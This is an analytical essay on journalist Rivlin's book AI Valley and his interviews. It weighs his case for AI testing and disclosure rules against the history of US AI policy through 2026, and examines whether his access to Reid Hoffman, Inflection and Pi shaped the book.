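Rivlin said less about the parts of the order closest to his own complaints about AI in hiring, tenant screening and sentencing. The order required federal agencies to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring by government contractors and in tenant screening, and it commissioned a report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. Rivlin summed up the speech as an instruction to stop the hand-wringing and win the race against China, which captures its tone. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported that Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The Associated Press (2025) reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple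 the industry. But he also said that safety concerns would not all be dropped.

Rivlin claimed that the first two summits were entirely about trust and safety. The summits did start with that focus, and Shivaram's *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (2025) describes a similar drift away from it. But the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, had already added innovation to its agenda.

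Rivlin saw 2023 as a missed opportunity to regulate AI. ChatGPT had come out while it was still too weak to do much harm, which gave people time to debate it. Altman asked the Senate for regulation that spring, and Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, brought in AI executives and researchers to brief senators. Rivlin told Digital Disruption that he would have been optimistic if the interview had taken place then. After that, the companies put winning ahead of safety, and politicians moved on to other issues.

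He contrasted this with social media, saying that Congress had taken 20 years to hold its first hearing. In fact, Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018, 14 years after he founded Facebook. Rivlin's larger point still holds, but Trump's repeal was only part of the reason the main safeguard was lost. Congress passed no law on testing in 2023 or 2024, so that safeguard was an order the next president could cancel on his own.

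### Would rules help the industry?

Rivlin addressed his best argument for guardrails to the companies. He argued that a personal agent is useful only if it knows its owner's private business, and that people will not share that with a company they distrust. He also expected that something bad would happen and that a frightened public would then demand much harsher rules. Modest rules now would help guard against that.

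His evidence that the public was already uneasy is sound. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 11% were more excited than concerned. His inference that people who distrust AI will refuse to use it is weaker. Matt Lucas, his host in Saratoga Springs, opened by saying that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and many of them evidently use it despite their doubts.

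Rivlin's favourite precedent was the railroad. Trains killed many people in the 19th century, the government set standards over the companies' objections, and the public gained the confidence to ride. His example of track width was a poor one, because the railroads did much of that standardising themselves. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 supports his argument better. It forced companies to fit air brakes and automatic couplers, which had a clear safety purpose, though it mainly protected railroad workers. It also came after years of deaths, a sequence he hoped AI could avoid.

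There has since been a political backlash, even though the disaster has not happened. In Saratoga Springs, Rivlin warned that data centres were pushing up electricity bills in states such as Virginia and Ohio. According to WilmerHale, candidates from both parties campaigned a year later on rising electricity bills, job losses and children's use of chatbots. However, Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue.

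### The case for going faster

Accelerationists think caution also harms people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023): "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He argued that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and that letting people die by holding it back was "a form of murder".

Rivlin answered this argument by questioning the accelerationists' motives. He told Fresh Air that their "real agenda" was to make billions or trillions of dollars with nobody in their way. For a few million dollars, he said, men such as Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos could have a friend in the White House. He later told Digital Disruption that Musk had put about $250 million into the 2024 election.

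Andreessen has an obvious interest in light rules because his firm invests in AI, but he could still be right. Rivlin himself expected AI to reduce cancer deaths, so he can't treat delay as harmless. A better answer available to him was that a duty to test a model and report the results need not delay it by much.

In Paris, Vance said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules will benefit the public or the incumbent. A company like Google can afford compliance more easily than a startup can. Rules meant to address the other dangers Rivlin feared could therefore worsen concentration, his biggest fear, and he did not discuss this in his interviews. The closest he came to a remedy for concentration was to approve of the attention to data in the antitrust case against Google. In September 2025, a federal judge ordered the company to share some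 of its search data with competitors.

### How much did he propose, and what exists now?

Beyond testing and disclosure, Rivlin offered few details. When a member of the Saratoga Springs audience asked which regulations he would create by magic, he cited Biden's order again, praised a California bill, and admitted that he mainly wanted a public discussion. He did not say which models a law should cover, who should enforce it, or what should happen to a model that failed its tests. He doubted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, would sign the bill, given Newsom's wealthy donors in the technology industry, but Newsom had signed it six days earlier. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

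The federal government has since returned to testing, on a voluntary basis. Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, after refusing an earlier version in May. Under the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for a review of up to 30 days, PBS reported. The order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance before release, according to Tech Policy Press. It gives the government a more direct part in testing than Biden's order did through company reports, but developers can decline, and the classified tests do not cover Rivlin's concerns about bias or surveillance.

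States have gone further. California and New York regulate the most advanced models, and Colorado passed a law against discrimination by algorithms, which comes closest to what Rivlin wanted for hiring and housing. The Trump administration has opposed these laws. A December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to deal with state AI laws, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The department also joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, according to Pillsbury.

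Congress had still not acted by the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government stop a dangerous release, which is more than Rivlin ever asked for. The draft would also override state laws. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

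Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and WilmerHale expects the new Congress to question companies about how they test models before release. Smith thinks a federal standard is now possible. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. For now, no federal law requires developers to do the two things Rivlin asked for.

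## Did his access to Reid Hoffman shape the book?

*AI Valley* began with an email Hoffman sent in 2022 to about 2,500 people, whom he addressed as friends. It announced Inflection AI, the first company he had co-founded since LinkedIn. Hoffman explained that people had always had to learn a machine's language, and that machines would now learn theirs. Rivlin was on the list, and he told his audience in Saratoga Springs that on another day he might have deleted the message.

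Hoffman then got Rivlin into several companies, including Inflection and OpenAI, according to HarperCollins's description of the book, which New Books Network reprints. Publishers like to advertise access, but Rivlin's own account is similar. He calls Hoffman the best-connected person in Silicon Valley and an ideal character for a storyteller, because Hoffman's career ran through most of the events Rivlin wanted to describe. Hoffman studied AI at Stanford in the late 1980s, when a program could barely tell a circle from a square. He helped fund OpenAI in 2015 and was investing heavily in self-driving vehicles by 2017.

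That career also gave Hoffman a financial interest in much of the story. He was a partner at the venture firm Greylock, a director of Microsoft from 2017, and a director of OpenAI until March 2023. *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (Liedtke, 2025), a January interview with the Associated Press, put his fortune at $2.6 billion. Hoffman was then promoting *Superagency*, an optimistic book about AI that he wrote with Greg Beato. When Rivlin's book came out two months later, Hoffman stood to gain if it made readers feel better about AI.

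### Who says the book is too kind?

Poole (2025) made the clearest complaint from a professional critic in *Is AI a saviour or a demon?*, a review for the wealth magazine *Spear's*. He wrote that the book "sometimes reads like a hagiography of Hoffman", whom it describes as Silicon Valley's philosopher-king. He also thought Rivlin took Mustafa Suleyman very seriously, given that Suleyman isn't widely credited with much of DeepMind's technical work. The book describes Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman and later shared a Nobel Prize, as "snide" for questioning Suleyman's skills.

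Poole did not say that access had caused any of this, but Betsy T., a reader on Goodreads, made that connection. In November 2025 she saw a danger that the book was "too forgiving to its subjects", because Rivlin owed Hoffman, Suleyman and others for giving him access. She gave no example, and she enjoyed the book. The same criticism does not appear in the other 28 reader reviews on the page, though Charles Reed found the tone on Microsoft uncritical. One reader recommended the book as neutral, and another, E.R. Burgess, thought the access set it apart. On NetGalley, where publishers give out early copies, an advance reader mentioned that Hoffman had helped Rivlin gain access and did not object.

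Some of Rivlin's admirers praise his empathy, the quality that bothered Poole. On Rivlin's web page, the journalist Joe Nocera calls him "unusually empathetic" and says he always conveys what his subjects are feeling and hoping.

Nobody on Fresh Air or in Saratoga Springs asked Rivlin whether his access to Hoffman had shaped the book. Batchelor opened his interview by remarking that Hoffman charms people and asked what that gift was, but he didn't ask whether Hoffman had charmed Rivlin.

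### The company he chose

Rivlin first planned to follow three startups. According to Sandbox Labs AI, he told the NFX audience that they were Inflection, Runway (a company founded by artists that turns text into video), and an underdog he did not name. Poole says the finished book follows only Inflection.

Two Goodreads readers, one writing in Vietnamese, suggested that the book's title should refer to Hoffman and Suleyman's failure. That counts against the charge of hagiography, since these readers remembered the book as the story of how its heroes lost.

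In his interviews, Rivlin blamed Inflection's end on the cost of building models. The founders gave the same reason, and it is a kind one because it doesn't question anyone's judgement. But Inflection's product, Pi, had other problems. By late 2023 it had about 2% of the consumer market, while ChatGPT had more than half, according to a summary of the book by a Goodreads reader named Jung. Pi also could not remember earlier conversations, a serious fault in a product meant to be a lifelong companion. If the summary is accurate, Rivlin described these weaknesses in the book but emphasized them less on tour.

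Rivlin also left out Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board when he told the story of the Microsoft deal to Digital Disruption and in Saratoga Springs. Hoffman had co-founded the company that lost its staff in the deal, and he was a director of Microsoft, which hired them. Rivlin had no wish to hide the seat, because at NFX he listed it among the things that made Hoffman such a useful character. But a director with such an interest would normally stay out of the decision, and listeners who were not told about the seat could not know to ask whether Hoffman had.

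The choice of Inflection probably affected Rivlin's argument more than any fondness for Hoffman did. His claim that startups could not afford to compete rests largely on Inflection, the startup he knew best. If he had spent the same year inside Anthropic, he might have reached a different conclusion.

### A friendly test of Pi

Reporters usually try to make a new chatbot misbehave, but Rivlin told Fresh Air that he wanted to use Pi "in a more authentic way". So he talked to it about his son's brain surgery, which went well. When he described a funny moment with the neurosurgeon, Pi joked back about teenagers. Rivlin found Pi a little too perfect and thought it asked too many questions.

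Rivlin's doubts about machine empathy show that he had kept some distance. He is warmer on his web page, where he writes "I loved Pi" and says it had more emotional intelligence than its rivals.

Hoffman makes a stronger claim for Pi. He told Liedtke that if a user calls it a best friend, it replies that it is an AI companion and asks about the user's real friends. Rivlin's conversation with Pi could not test this claim, because he is a stable adult with a family around him, and the harder cases are users who have nobody else.

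Rivlin warmed to AI partly because of Hoffman and partly because of his own experience with ChatGPT. When it came out, he expected to be unimpressed, and he asked it for a 5,000-word proposal for a book about AI. Within a minute it produced one that was serviceable but flat. The real proposal took him a week to write. He told Digital Disruption that he had been sceptical of internet companies in the 1990s, and that he enjoyed having his expectations overturned this time.

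### Whom did he trust?

Rivlin's praise and criticism don't divide neatly into praise for Hoffman's friends and criticism of other people, as would be expected if Rivlin had protected Hoffman in return for access.

| Person | Rivlin's judgement in 2025 | Connection to Hoffman |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | "A great CEO" | Co-founded Inflection with him |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive | Arguably the best head of any public company | Runs a company Hoffman helps to oversee |
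| Mark Zuckerberg | Courted Trump to avoid rules, but was "brilliant" to release Meta's models openly | Hoffman was an early investor in Facebook |
| Elon Musk | Courted Trump for the same reason | Worked with him at PayPal |
| Sam Altman | Charming and brilliant, but dishonest | Hoffman funded OpenAI and sat on its board |

Rivlin's praise for Nadella is weak evidence that Hoffman influenced the book. Microsoft's value rose about tenfold in Nadella's first decade as chief executive, and Rivlin had already written about an unflattering era in the company's history in *The Plot to Get Bill Gates* (1999).

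Rivlin's comments about Altman are the best test of whether his access to Hoffman shaped the book. Rivlin called Altman "squirrely" in Saratoga Springs and said he did not trust him. He said OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 because Altman had told different directors different things, and that Altman got his job back because people stood to lose money without him. He also said OpenAI had abandoned safety under Altman. These are Rivlin's opinions, and a Goodreads reader named Tim says Rivlin did not interview Altman for the book.

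OpenAI gave a different account. After nearly all its employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, the company hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and it announced the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman, that worries about product safety had not driven the board's decision, and that his conduct did not require his removal. When Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned that May and complained that safety had taken a back seat, Altman agreed that there was much more to do and said OpenAI was committed to doing it. WilmerHale's findings fit Rivlin's description of a board that no longer believed its chief executive, but they do not support the idea that the board acted over safety.

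In December 2023, Hoffman said publicly that the world was better off with Altman in charge of OpenAI. Rivlin's harshest judgement in the story is of Altman, and this disagreement with his main source is good evidence that he could think for himself.

Rivlin's criticism of political money is less even-handed. He told Digital Disruption that technology had become perhaps the largest special interest in the history of politics, and he named Musk and the cryptocurrency industry but not Hoffman. Yet Hoffman was among Kamala Harris's biggest supporters in Silicon Valley, as Liedtke pointed out to Rivlin. Musk's candidate won and gave him a role in government, which is a fair reason to treat the two men differently. But if the objection is that wealthy investors have too much influence on politics, it applies to Hoffman too.

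### A bloomer with a gloomer's worries

Rivlin took more than the word "bloomer" from Hoffman's circle. He said AI gives people "superpowers", as Hoffman does, according to a summary on Audioboom. His two favourite benefits, a tutor and a doctor in every pocket, are ones Hoffman has promoted for years. He also admired the name of Microsoft's Copilot because users can tell from it that the software is there to help and not to take charge. None of these ideas is unique to Hoffman, but together they make Rivlin sound a lot like him.

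The labels favour Hoffman, who popularised them. In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato say that gloomers criticise AI and also criticise doomers for distracting from nearer problems with talk of extinction. Rivlin made the same complaint in Saratoga Springs, where he said doomers had "the wrong concerns".

Yet Rivlin left gloomers out of his own explanations. Without them, a person who worries about biased hiring software can choose only the doomers, the zoomers or Hoffman's own group, the bloomers. Rivlin may have been saving time on air, but the shorter list makes Hoffman's position look like the only sensible one.

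Of the four groups, Rivlin falls between the gloomers and the bloomers. He shared the gloomers' worries, but *Superagency* describes gloomers as wanting officials to control what companies may release, while he wanted only outside testing and disclosure. He also agreed with the bloomers that weak models should be released to the public early so that society could adapt.

Rivlin was stricter on regulation than Hoffman. When Liedtke asked Hoffman whether he agreed with Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley that it was time to ease up on Biden's regulation of technology, Hoffman said, "I do." Rivlin leaned the other way and regretted the repeal of Biden's AI order. Hoffman was not necessarily endorsing that repeal, because the question was about technology in general.

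Hoffman was more careful than Rivlin about extinction. He told Liedtke that he does not worry much about a risk if it is no greater than that of driving to the airport, but that if a risk could threaten humanity, people should put more effort into steering. Rivlin's jokes about laser-eyed robots leave out the possibility of such a threat.

Davies described Hoffman as very optimistic and asked where Rivlin stood, which gave Rivlin a direct chance to separate himself from Hoffman. Rivlin replied that AI would do incredible things but that people were overstating it, and he did not name Hoffman as one of those people.

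His complaint about the press is closer to an industry view. At NFX he said journalists had done a "lousy job", and joked that they had spent perhaps two or three days on how amazing ChatGPT was before turning to cheating and ruined schools. But he told Digital Disruption that he wanted more coverage of weapons, surveillance and scams. He also warned the investors at NFX to "read the room", because the public they hoped to charge for AI was hostile to it.

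### The "original sin"

Rivlin prefers to tell social issues through people, which lets a reader see why someone made a decision and what they lost by it. This works less well for people who had no part in the decision and don't socialise with people like Musk, such as a jobseeker rejected by software or a novelist whose work was used in a model without payment. Even inside the industry, the method favours people who give the writer access. Poole noticed that the book doesn't directly show Hassabis's work on proteins, which won him the Nobel Prize.

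A listener in Saratoga Springs argued that people should stop talking about AI as if it were a force of its own and name the people behind it, starting with Altman. The listener asked whether AI would have developed differently if companies had needed contracts with writers before using their work, and had paid for the electricity their data centres would need. The listener added that public money had funded the early research, and that in a democracy the public should have a say.

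Rivlin agreed. He said universities and government grants had produced the basic research, and other people had worked out how to get rich from it. He called using the work of writers, artists and musicians without paying them AI's "original sin".

At NFX in April, Rivlin said that Meta had used all ten of his earlier books to train its Llama model. He joked that he had received no money but would have been angrier if his books had been left out. He said he would rather have a million people borrow a book from a library than 50,000 buy it, and he hoped writers would at least get fractions of a penny. By October he expected the courts to side with the AI companies, which he thought unfortunate. Two federal judges had done so that June in cases about training on books, though one stressed that other authors might win with better evidence. In September Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5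 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over pirated copies, not over training itself.

The listener had also asked how the public could keep watch over the people in charge, which Rivlin answered less completely. He said that Altman, Hoffman, Musk and others had started OpenAI as a nonprofit because they did not trust Google or Microsoft with AI. He said the prospect of enormous profits then changed OpenAI, and he now considered it "worse than any of them". He named Hoffman among the idealists and blamed Altman for the change.

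Hoffman was on OpenAI's board in March 2019, when it announced a profit-making arm, and his charitable foundation was one of that arm's first investors. Four months later Microsoft, where he was also a director, invested $1 billion. Hoffman may have had good reasons, since OpenAI needed far more money than donors were offering. But the listener had asked Rivlin to name the people responsible, and he named only Altman.
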